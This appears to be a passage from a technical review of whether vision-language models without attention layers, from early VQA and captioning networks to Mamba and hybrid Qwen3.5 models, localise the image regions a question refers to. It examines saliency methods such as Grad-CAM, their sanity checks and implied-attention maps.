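The question now affects the result, both through $q_d$ and through the layers after the multiplication. But only the last factor involves location, and it depends on the image alone. The question can therefore strengthen, weaken or zero out each entry of the image vector, but it can't directly strengthen one place in the picture.

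If the network averages its feature maps over the whole image, the last factor is the same in every cell, so the question can reweight features but not locations. VGG's fully connected layers have separate weights for each location, so a question about the car on the left could favour entries that respond to red only on that side. Such entries would be useful for VQA but of little use for classifying photographs, which is the task VGG was trained on, and the VQA training didn't fine-tune its layers.

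Grad-CAM couldn't show this kind of selection very well even if the model had learned it, because it averages the gradient over all cells. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains that each feature map therefore enters the sum with a single weight, so its contribution must keep the map's pattern or exactly invert it. If a feature map responds equally to a red car and a red hydrant, its contribution will highlight both equally, whichever one the question is about. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.

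Reweighting features can still change the Grad-CAM map a lot. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, and if some respond to cars and others to hydrants, the Grad-CAM map can move from the car to the hydrant when the question changes. However, a map that highlights the car doesn't show that the model used the car's colour to answer.

#### Finding the car without reading its colour

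Suppose a network has separate feature maps for red, blue, cars and hydrants, and averages each over the image. One photograph shows a red car and a blue hydrant, and another shows a blue car and a red hydrant:

| Feature map | Photo 1: car | Photo 1: hydrant | Photo 2: car | Photo 2: hydrant | Average in both photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
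| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hydrant | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The averages are the same, so the model must give the same answer to "What colour is the car?" for both photographs. Multiplying the averages by a question vector doesn't help, because averaging has already removed the information about which colour belongs to which object. But the question can raise the weight of the car feature, and the Grad-CAM map would then highlight the car in both photographs. The map would look right even though the model could not determine the car's colour.

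Soft attention avoids the problem by giving most of the weight to the car's cell before averaging, so the average mostly reflects the car's colour. Real networks without attention also have less of a problem than this example suggests, since some of their features may respond specifically to red cars. But they can't have a separate feature for every combination someone might ask about.

### Changing the question and keeping the photograph

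A direct test would ask about two objects in the same photograph, preferably with questions that have the same answer. In their fire hydrant example, Selvaraju and colleagues changed the answer instead of the question. Kim and colleagues did change the question. Their Multimodal Residual Network (MRN) also has no attention layer, but it multiplies the question and image vectors three times in a row. It reached 61.84% on the VQA benchmark, about the same as HieCoAtt's 62.1%.

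To see how the question changed the image vector, they compared the vector before and after the multiplication and traced the difference back to the pixels. In a photograph of a man pointing at a giraffe, the map for one question highlighted the giraffe. The map for "Can you see trees?" highlighted the giraffe less and a tree in the background more. They argue from such maps that MRN is an "implicit attention model".

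However, they also note that the differences are too subtle to assess objectively. In one of their failure cases, the map highlights a cat that the question doesn't mention, and they say the model sometimes finds objects regardless of the question.

Their maps are also hard to interpret for a mathematical reason. If $m$ is the vector that the question multiplies the image vector $V$ by, the difference they trace back is

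$$V - m \odot V = (1 - m) \odot V$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. An entry that the question leaves unchanged has $m = 1$ and adds nothing to the map. An entry that the question switches off has $m = 0$ and counts fully. The map therefore shows the sources of the features that the question altered most, including those it removed. The tree might be bright because the model used it or because the model suppressed it.

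### Bringing the question in earlier

The car and hydrant example fails because the question arrives after the averaging. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, moved it forward. They let the question rescale and shift whole feature maps inside the convolutional layers:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(F_c) = \gamma_c F_c + \beta_c$$

The network computes $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ from the question and uses the same values at every location, so, as in the earlier models, the question cannot directly determine a location. Unlike in those models, each cell can still combine its features afterwards.

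In the example, suppose a question about the car makes the network calculate $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + 2 \times \text{car} - 4)$ in every cell. The result is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 for the red car and 0 for the blue car and both hydrants. Because the new feature responds only to a red car, its value differs between the two photographs even after pooling. For a question about the hydrant, the factor of 2 would move to the hydrant feature. The network picks out the right place by changing only the scale of its features. Perez and colleagues describe this as feature modulation that "indirectly results in spatial modulation".

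They tested the design on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as what colour the other object is that has the same shape as a large brown one. These questions make it hard to succeed without connecting attributes to the right objects. The table gives some of the accuracies they list:

| Model | All questions (%) | Reading an attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46.8 | 36.8 |
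| Question vector and image features, no attention | 52.3 | 49.3 |
| Soft attention | 76.6 | 82.6 |
| FiLM, no attention | 97.7 | 99.1 |

The model that combines the question with the image features only at the end gains 5.5 points of accuracy from seeing the image. Soft attention helps much more, and FiLM does even better without attention. The models differ in other ways, so the point at which the question enters may not explain the whole gap. But the question's effect on the scale of the features is clearly essential to FiLM, because accuracy fell by 65.4 points when Perez and colleagues replaced the scaling factor $\gamma$ with its average over the training set.

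FiLM also gives more direct evidence of location than Grad-CAM does. Before its final classifier, it keeps only the highest value of each feature map. That value comes from a single cell, so Perez and colleagues could plot the cells that supplied the features. In their examples, these cells lie on the object that the answer refers to or on all the objects that the question mentions. The locations are less accurate in an example with a wrong answer. The plot also doesn't show how much the answer depended on each cell.

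The result is more convincing because one variant still reached 95.3% without coordinates and with added layers that can't pass information between cells. Each cell in that variant can use only the image features already at its location. But Perez and colleagues give no localisation score for any version, and generated scenes are much simpler than photographs.

FiLM is evidence that a network can find what a question asks about without an attention layer, but not that the model Goyal and Selvaraju examined can do so, which receives the question only after the image has been reduced to a single vector. Calling that model "surprisingly good at localizing" is too strong. Its maps agree with human maps more often than random ones do, but that could be because they favor the middle of the picture. The scores support little more than Goyal's cautious conclusion that such a model may sometimes attend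 to relevant regions.

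## Where does the localisation come from when nobody trained for it?

Selvaraju and colleagues find it "somewhat surprising" that captioning and VQA models localise anything, because their training never links words to regions. The language task may teach the network to locate things, since a model that can find a hydrant will answer more questions about hydrants correctly. Or the ability may come from the convolutional image encoder, which was trained to classify photographs before the network was trained on questions or captions.

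### What VQA training could change

In the VQA model that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, part of the localisation comes from the image encoder, which was taken from an image classifier and left unchanged during VQA training. Its feature maps are therefore exactly the ones the classifier would compute for the same photograph. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of these feature maps, and VQA training can affect only the weights, so it can give more weight to a feature map that responds to hydrants but can't create one.

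A map can look sensible even if these weights contain almost no information. If they were all equal and positive, the map would show where the encoder responds most strongly overall, often on a conspicuous object. Comparing the map with one made using the weights from an unrelated question would show how much the learned weights add.

So the spatial patterns in this model come from training on image classification, and training on VQA could only affect which of them the model uses. This doesn't explain how a classifier learns to respond to objects in particular places when its training labels describe only the whole image.

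### Location from image-level labels

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network from scratch on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled only with one of 205 scene types, such as "bedroom" or "bookstore". They showed crowd workers the image regions that most strongly activated each unit (one unit produces one feature map) and asked what the regions had in common. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, although no label mentioned any of these.

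The units also responded to fairly small areas. In theory, each could draw on a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of the image, recorded how each unit's response changed, and found that the area affecting the response was only about 72 pixels wide on average.

They also tested whether the network's output depended on objects. Starting from a correctly classified scene, they repeatedly removed the object whose absence lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

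Which detectors emerge depends on the training task. In the scene network, the number of units that detected each kind of object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a scene. A network with the same design, trained on ImageNet, had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. This is consistent with Ramanishka and colleagues' finding that the captioner they tested did well on animals. But 115 of the scene network's 256 units didn't detect objects.

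Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, measured localisation more directly. They froze seven layers of a network trained on ImageNet and added new layers, which they trained using only a list of the objects in each photograph. The new layers score each window of the image, and the highest score decides whether the object is present. The location counts as correct if the peak falls inside the object's box, with a margin of 18 pixels. The table gives average precision, which combines deciding whether an object is present with finding it:

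| Method | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 50.9 | 19.1 |
| Trained on image-level labels | 74.5 | 41.2 |
| Also given object locations in training | 72.3 | 42.9 |
| R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes | 74.8 | |

The first two rows use the same scores for whether an object is present, so the gap of more than 20 points comes entirely from location. Centre bias can't explain it. Giving the network the correct locations during training made little difference overall, though it helped with small sports equipment such as frisbees and tennis rackets.

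This is strong evidence that frozen ImageNet features contain location information, but it doesn't show that a VQA model uses that information. The network of Oquab and colleagues searches for the best window before answering, whereas the VQA model reduces the photograph to a single vector without such a search.

Class activation mapping skips the search and reads location from a classifier that averages its feature maps. On ImageNet, a result counts as correct only if the network names the object and draws a good enough box around it. Zhou and colleagues' best network had an error rate of 43.0% when allowed five guesses. On separate test images, the error was 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes. They describe the 37.1% as close to the 34.2% of AlexNet trained with boxes. However, their network was a version of GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error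 of 26.7%. They also kept the more elaborate rule because it improved results on the validation images, so location labels played a small part.

Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 locates objects about as well as class activation mapping on a modified one. Their error rates with one guess are 56.51% and 57.20%, respectively. These figures include naming errors, which were more common in the modified network. Among the images that each network named correctly, Grad-CAM drew a good box for about 62% and class activation mapping for about 64%. An ordinary classifier therefore contains most of what these methods need to find an object before anyone attaches a language model.

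### Where image-level labels fall short

The box scores are lower than the scores for position because classifiers often respond to only part of an object. When Oquab and colleagues tested boxes on PASCAL photographs, average precision fell from 43.5 to 11.7 when the required overlap with the object rose from 10% to 50%. They suggest that the network concentrates on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller. *CAM Back Again* (2024) describes the same tendency in class activation maps. Some of the error comes from the maps themselves, since *Region-CAM* (2025) gets better boxes than Grad-CAM from a standard pretrained VGG-16.

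Background that predicts the label is a harder problem. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a duck on water. Photographs of ducks may show water more often than feet, so water can be better evidence for the label "duck". If a patch of feet gives "duck" a probability of 0.6 and a patch of water gives it 0.7, any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. Estimating these probabilities more accurately wouldn't help, because they could already be correct. The training data would need to change, for example by adding photographs of water without ducks.

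The network that Oquab and colleagues trained was good at deciding whether a photograph contained a baseball bat but worse at locating it, probably because a baseball field is strong evidence that a bat is present. VQA training could easily teach the same shortcut, since a model can often answer a question about the sport from the field alone.

Progress on this kind of localisation has been slower than published scores suggested. Reported accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.6% for class activation mapping to 48.7% for a later method. But Choe and colleagues found no major improvement in the five most recent methods they tested when all methods had the same number of location labels for tuning. A follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), includes a baseline that always chooses the centre. On ImageNet, even GC-Net, which localises much worse than class activation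 mapping, scores above that baseline.

### Encoders fine-tuned on captions

The case for learning is stronger for neuraltalk2, because its training on COCO captions also changed its VGG-16 encoder. Captions name several things in one photograph, and a network can predict them better if it has separate features for, say, a man and a pizza. The scene network developed detectors for what was useful in its task, and caption training could similarly strengthen detectors for the things people mention.

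But fine-tuning starts from an encoder that can already locate many objects. Selvaraju and colleagues tested neuraltalk2 only after fine-tuning, with no frozen version for comparison. The highlighted kites and the high ratios inside DenseCap's boxes could therefore come from ImageNet, from the captions, or from both. Show and Tell had a frozen encoder, but its 30.0% on the pointing test can't be compared with neuraltalk2's results because the model, the test and the captions were all different.

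### Randomising the weights

A map might also look sensible without any training at all. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere, so even random filters produce feature maps that follow the layout of the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, work through the simplest case, a network with one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient of its output $l$ with respect to a pixel is

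$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the ReLU is either active everywhere or inactive everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. The pattern of active positions changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. The outline of a bird can therefore appear in the map of a network that has never learned anything about birds.

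Adebayo and colleagues tested which maps depend on training by replacing the learned weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, even when the whole network was random. Randomising one layer at a time gave a similar result.

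A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented, while guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM passes and guided backpropagation fails, but on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, both were among the maps that changed least. Coarse, smooth maps may score high on this measure even when the highlighted area moves. Even a map that passes can be wrong about what the output depends on, because passing only requires it to change with the weights.

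These results matter for VQA because, of the methods used on the attention-free model, guided backpropagation correlated best with human maps (0.292). If its maps barely depend on the weights, much of that score could come from edges in the photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors". Goyal's use of absolute values also calls for caution. For two other kinds of gradient map, Adebayo and colleagues found that absolute values stayed similar after randomisation, even though the correlation between signed values fell to about zero.

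*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the failure of guided backpropagation, arguing that the result of the weight test depends on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, so their similarity proves little. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to name, and its maps differed from those of a random network. It passed the modified tests, as did plain gradients.

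This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training, but it gives little support to the VQA result. A model trained only to name shapes can ignore digits in all its layers, whereas a VQA encoder needs features for anything a question might mention. The nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in Selvaraju's example came from a classifier that recognises both animals. In another rerun of the tests, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, which fits the idea that blocking negative gradients is what makes a method insensitive to them.

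### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would keep the design of the VQA model fixed and vary only how its encoder was trained:

| Encoder | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | Localisation from the architecture alone |
| ImageNet weights, frozen | What image classification adds |
| ImageNet weights, fine-tuned on VQA | What VQA adds to the feature maps |
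| Random weights, trained on VQA | Whether VQA can teach location by itself |

Each version also needs a control trained on shuffled data, in which every question keeps its answer but gets a random photograph. The control could still learn that "tennis" often follows "What sport", but it couldn't learn to connect the words with anything in the image. With a frozen ImageNet encoder, any advantage of the normal model over this control would have to come from choosing better among the inherited feature maps.

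Every version's map should explain the same answer to each question, even if some versions would have answered differently. Otherwise a weak model's map might score badly only because it explains a wrong answer.

The score has to control for the centre of the image, which the earlier test with two questions about one photograph does. For questions $q$ and $q'$, with model maps $m_q$ and $m_{q'}$, human maps $h_q$ and $h_{q'}$, and rank correlation $r$, that test becomes

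$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,r(m_q, h_q) - r(m_q, h_{q'}) + r(m_{q'}, h_{q'}) - r(m_{q'}, h_q)\,\big]$$

A map that ignores the question gets a $D$ of exactly zero. A model could find objects well and still ignore the question, so $D$ should be reported with a partial correlation that controls for centre bias. If the localisation is inherited from ImageNet training, the frozen ImageNet encoder should score about as well as the fine-tuned one on both measures. If it comes from VQA training, fine-tuning should raise $D$, and shuffling the photographs should remove the gain.

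None of the studies described so far makes this comparison. Selvaraju and Goyal scored VQA maps against human ones without varying how the encoder was trained, and Adebayo and colleagues randomised image classifiers but no VQA or captioning models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the randomisation tests to detectors, which do learn from bounding boxes.

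Part of the experiment would need no training. Anyone with the VQA model and Goyal's 1,374 question-image pairs could randomise the encoder, recompute the guided backpropagation maps and compare them with the human maps again. If the correlation stayed near 0.29, the original score would be almost no evidence of what the model had learned.

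## Do models that replace attention with state-space layers localise too?

The captioning and VQA models without attention described so far date from 2015 to 2017. Researchers have since returned to attention-free designs, mainly to save computation. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Detailed photographs therefore require a lot of computation. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a 4K image that becomes about 8,100 tokens.

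A state-space layer processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running state of fixed size, much like the LSTM in an early captioner, so the work per token stays the same however long the sequence gets. The best-known is Mamba, from 2023. It doesn't compute a weight for each image location, but its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, so a researcher can work out the weights afterwards.

### The weights implied by a running state

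Mamba handles each entry in a token's vector, or channel, separately. For one channel, with input $x_t$ at step $t$, the layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ sets how the new token enters it, and $C_t$ sets what the output $y_t$ takes from it. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

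$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j\,x_j$$

where the bracket equals 1 for $j = t$. The factor in front of $x_j$ is the weight of token $j$ in output $t$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these weights and used them to make region maps.

Suppose that the state is a single number, that $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and that $A_2 = 0.1$ and $A_3 = 0.9$. Then

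$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.1x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_3 = 0.9\,h_2 + x_3 = 0.09x_1 + 0.9x_2 + x_3$$

The third output weights the three inputs by 0.09, 0.9 and 1. Unlike soft attention weights, these don't sum to one, and with other values of $B$ and $C$ some could be negative. The layer also discarded most of the first token at step 2, before the third token arrived, so if the third token is a question about the first, the layer can't recover the information it discarded.

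A larger state makes that less of a problem. Suppose the state has two entries, and a patch showing a car writes only to the first and a patch showing a hydrant only to the second. A later token for "car" could have $C_t = (1, 0)$ and read only the first entry, and a token for "hydrant" could have $C_t = (0, 1)$ and read only the second. The question would then determine which place the model reads from, even though it came after the image. The VQA model that Selvaraju and Goyal examined couldn't do this directly. But the state has a fixed number of entries, and hundreds of patches have to share them.

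The choice also requires $A$, $B$ and $C$ to depend on the tokens, as they do in Mamba. In most earlier state-space layers they were fixed after training, so the implied weights, and any map made from them, would be the same for every photograph.

The weighted sum is exact for one layer and one input, but a patch's weight isn't the effect of removing that patch. The patch's content also helps to set $A$ and $B$, so removing it would change the weights of other patches. Each channel also has its own set of weights, and Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small vision model, has 384 channels per layer, whereas a transformer of similar size has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one map per layer.

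### The order in which the model reads the image

The patches of a photograph have no natural order, so the model needs a scan order, usually row by row from the top left. In a 14 × 14 grid, a patch's left-hand neighbour is one step back, but the patch directly above it is 14 steps back. If $A$ were 0.9 at every step and the other factors were 1, the left-hand neighbour would have a weight of 0.9 and the patch above 0.23. The first patch would have a weight of about a billionth when the model reached the last. With a single scan direction, a patch also can't affect any patch that comes before it.

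Trained models partly overcome this. Vision Mamba scans the image in both directions, and researchers add the weights from both scans. Ali and colleagues also found bands spaced one image row apart in the weights, which suggests that patches draw on the patches above and below them.

The scan order still affects the maps. Vision Mamba classifies an image from one extra token, which designers have placed in the middle of the sequence or at an end. When Ali and colleagues averaged the weights over the test set, the patches near that token had the most influence on it. When the token is in the middle, those patches lie in the middle rows of the picture. The design can therefore produce a centre bias before the model has learned anything about where photographers put their subjects.

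### Tests of the implied maps

Ali and colleagues made maps in three ways, each with a counterpart for transformers. The first averages the raw weights over the layers. The second, rollout, multiplies the layers' weights together to trace influence from the patches to the last layer. The third, attribution, also uses the gradient of a chosen class, so only it can give different maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph.

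A Mamba block contains more than the recurrence, however. A short convolution first mixes each token with the ones just before it, and a gate then multiplies each output by a number that depends on the token. If the gate is close to zero in some channel, that channel contributes almost nothing, but a map based on the recurrence alone counts it in full. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, therefore wrote the whole block as one matrix:

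$$H = W\,\hat{\alpha}\,Z\,M$$

$M$ is the convolution, $Z$ is the activation function that follows it, $\hat{\alpha}$ contains the recurrence weights, and $W$ is the gate. Each entry of $H$ shows how much one token contributes to another through all four.

Both papers used the deletion test on ImageNet photographs, recording the classifier's accuracy while removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the least relevant pixels first, where accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They also turned the maps into outlines of the main object and compared them with human-drawn outlines. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged over object and background. All figures are percentages, and the "difference" column is the second accuracy minus the first.

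| Map | Network | Accuracy, most relevant removed first | Accuracy, least relevant removed first | Difference | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| | Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 45.1 |
| | Mamba, whole block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 | 47.9 |
| | Mamba, recurrence only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |
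| | Mamba, whole block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 58.5 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 60.6 |
| | Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 | 54.2 |
| | Mamba, whole block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 62.5 |

The difference between the two accuracies is more informative than either alone. With the recurrence-only raw weights, for example, Mamba's accuracy was lower than the transformer's whichever pixels were blacked out first. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. Even with a random map, a fragile network would score well on the first test and badly on the second, but the difference would be about zero.

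The whole-block maps are clearly better than the recurrence-only maps, and this comparison is fair because both explain the same kind of network. The comparison with transformers is less certain because both the networks and the maps differ. Ali and colleagues warn against using these tests to conclude that one network is more explainable than another. Still, the results show that the maps needn't be worse when a model has no attention layer.

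Wolf and colleagues also removed parts of the matrix one at a time. The overlap for attribution fell from 62.5 to 55.8 without the gate and to 50.6 without the convolution. It was 53.2 with the recurrence alone, which is better than leaving out only the convolution. So adding a missing part to an incomplete map can make it less accurate.

The networks in these tests are image classifiers with no text input, so the tests don't show whether a model finds the regions relevant to a question, which matters most for VQA. The main results also have no centre baseline. Neither paper compares its vision maps with human gaze, and such a comparison would need to control for scan order as well as the usual centre bias. The average implied map over many photographs would be a good baseline, since it contains the effect of scan order but no information about the particular picture.

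### Mamba as the language model of a VLM

In *Shaking Up VLMs* (2024), Pantazopoulos and colleagues extended the comparison to models that also process text. They built VLMs in three sizes with Mamba as the language model, and matched each with a VLM built on Pythia, a transformer. Both used the same frozen image encoder, EVA-02, and were trained on the same data in the same order. EVA-02 is itself a transformer, so only the part of the Mamba models that combines the image with the text is attention-free. Because Mamba has no built-in encoding of position, they added tokens to mark the start and end of the image and the end of each row of patches.

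These are some of the results for the largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters in the language model. All are percentages except the captioning score:

| Task | Test set | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | COCO | 134.97 | 135.53 |
| Answering questions | VQAv2 | 75.08 | 76.08 |
| Answering questions | GQA | 59.76 | 60.41 |
| Reading text in photographs | TextVQA | 39.14 | 42.14 |
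| Locating a described object | RefCOCOg | 76.24 | 71.27 |
| Pointing to the answer | Visual7W | 86.61 | 82.50 |

Mamba was slightly better at captions and answers but about four to five points worse at the two grounding tasks, in which the model has to indicate a place in the image. Grounding is a more direct test of localisation than a region map, because the location is the model's output. But a model might use the right region for an answer and still be bad at giving the region's coordinates. The study didn't compute implied attention maps.

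*Shaking Up VLMs* gives solid evidence that transformers are better at grounding than Mamba models, but its conclusion that the gap widens in larger models depends on one odd result. Added up over six test sets, the gap grows from 25.9 points for the smallest pair of models to 27.4 and 29.5 for the others. On one of the six, a part of RefCOCO+, the smallest transformer scored only 45.4 against Mamba's 58.0, although transformers won every other grounding comparison. Without that test set, the gaps are 38.5, 23.5 and 25.7 points, so the smallest pair has the largest gap. The Mamba model in that pair was also about a fifth smaller than the transformer.

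#### Why finding a place is harder

One possible explanation is that Mamba has to select what to keep from the image before it receives the task. Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested this by putting the instruction before the image. On average, this improved Mamba's grounding a little and made almost no difference to the transformer, which stayed ahead. But the instruction specified only the type of task. The description of the object to find still came after the image, so Mamba had to retain information about everything in it. FiLM, the attention-free network that did well on generated scenes, had the full question while it processed the image. A fairer test of Mamba would put the full description before the image.

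They used an artificial task to test the other explanation, that Mamba is bad at retrieving one item from a long sequence. Each model read 50, 100 or 200 different symbols, then saw one of them again and had to give its position in the sequence. The transformer learned this from about 10% of the training data. Mamba needed nearly twice as much training when the sequence got longer, and some runs on long sequences never reached the 95% accuracy target.

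In the runs with 200 symbols, the transformer learned all positions at about the same rate. Mamba first learned to find symbols near the end, then those near the beginning, and finally those in the middle. If the same holds for image patches, the middle rows of a photograph, where the subject often is, would be the hardest to retrieve. Retrieval might also be harder than with 200 symbols, since the encoder divides each image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. But the symbols were arbitrary, whereas neighbouring patches of a photograph share a lot of information, so the model may not need to retrieve exactly the right one.

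### Models that mix both kinds of layer

Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggested combining state-space layers with some form of attention, and the Qwen3.5 VLMs of 2026 have a similar design. In each group of four layers, one uses full attention and three are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running state as Mamba does. *Spool* (2026) describes how attention layers keep a separate entry for each earlier token, while recurrent layers compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

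The state of a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys. Each token has a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The layer first fades the old state by a factor $g_t$ and looks up what is stored under the new key. It then writes the difference between that and the new value, with strength $\beta_t$:

$$S_t = g_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\,(v_t - g_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top, \qquad o_t = \frac{S_t^\top q_t}{\sqrt{d}}$$

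where $o_t$ is the output and $d$ is the length of a key. *TokenGate* (2026) describes these layers as having "no attention weights". That is true in the sense that the layer computes none, but a researcher can still derive implied weights, because the update has the same form as Mamba's:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad A_t = g_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

Unrolling it as before gives the weight of token $j$ in output $t$:

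$$\frac{\beta_j}{\sqrt{d}}\; q_t^\top A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, k_j$$

Under this formula, the scan order also affects how much weight identical objects get. Suppose a photograph contains two identical tennis rackets whose patches have the same key, and ignore fading and all other tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, the racket scanned second gets twice the weight of the one scanned first (0.5 against 0.25 before the common scaling). With $\beta = 1$, the second racket overwrites the first, so the map would highlight only one racket, and the scan order alone would determine which.

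#### What an attention map of a hybrid leaves out

Researchers who make attention maps for Qwen3.5 have mostly ignored the recurrent layers. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps for models of this design using only the full-attention layers, which are 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B and 16 of 64 in two larger models. Wang and colleagues likewise studied only the 128 attention heads in the 8 full-attention layers of Qwen3.5-4B.

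Models that mix recurrent and attention layers may rely little on the recurrent layers to carry image information to the text. In *Just MLPs*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-4B. In all 24 recurrent layers, they reset the state after the last image token to its value before the first, so later text tokens got no image information through those states. This had a limited effect on accuracy. Stopping the text from attending to the image in two full-attention layers, 11 and 15, caused a large drop on two benchmarks. Doing the same in the other six full-attention layers had a much smaller effect.

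So most of the image information needed for the text seems to reach it through a few attention layers. The recurrent route could still be a partial backup, since the attention layers were intact when Lei and colleagues reset the states. Blocking both routes together would test that. The reset also did not stop the recurrent layers from moving information from one image token to another before it reached the text. High attention on a token may therefore reflect information from a patch earlier in the scan.

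The recurrent layers may also influence which tokens attention selects. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models, the recurrent layers build the query that full attention uses to find earlier tokens. If this also holds for VLMs, an attention map shows which patches the model selected but not how it selected them.

Even among the full-attention layers, only a few heads may be worth mapping. Wang and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the evidence for a question. Switching off the top four lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. The ten highest-ranked heads are in layers 15, 19 and 23. Lei and colleagues found that layer 15 was one of the two most important layers, but that 19 and 23 were among the six less important ones. Wang and colleagues used questions about small details in high-resolution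 photographs, so which layers matter most may depend on the kind of question.

*Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) averaged the attention maps of all heads in each of five full-attention layers of Qwen3.5. The resulting maps were scattered, with high values on unrelated background. A few heads may still locate the object well, since averaging over all heads can easily hide them.

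The full-attention layers also have a gate on their output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the gate stops the model from wasting attention on the first token, whose share falls from 46.7% to 4.8%. This should give cleaner attention maps. But the gate can also shut off a head that attends strongly to the right patch, and a map that averages the weights over heads would still count that head in full. Maps of Mamba based on the recurrence alone had the same flaw, so scaling each head's weights by its gate before averaging would be worthwhile.

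## How are region maps made for current vision-language models?

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) includes an example in which the VLM Qwen2.5-VL answers "What is in the dishes?" in more than 40 words, mentioning rice, a serving spoon, a dark sauce or soup, vegetables and noodles, although the photograph shows no noodles. An early VQA classifier would have picked one short answer, and one region map would have explained it. Here every word can have its own map, and the map needed to check why the model mentioned noodles differs from the one needed to show which regions it relied on for the whole answer.

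Like current VLMs, the captioning models of 2015 generated one word at a time, and Grad-CAM could explain each word. But the method doesn't carry over directly to VLMs. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the last layer that still has a spatial grid, which in a VLM is the final layer, because the image tokens keep their positions throughout. A word's score is computed from the final-layer features at the position that predicts it, and nothing after that layer moves information between positions, so the gradient of the score with respect to the image tokens' final features is zero. Useful gradients have to come from earlier layers or from the text tokens' attention weights on the image tokens.

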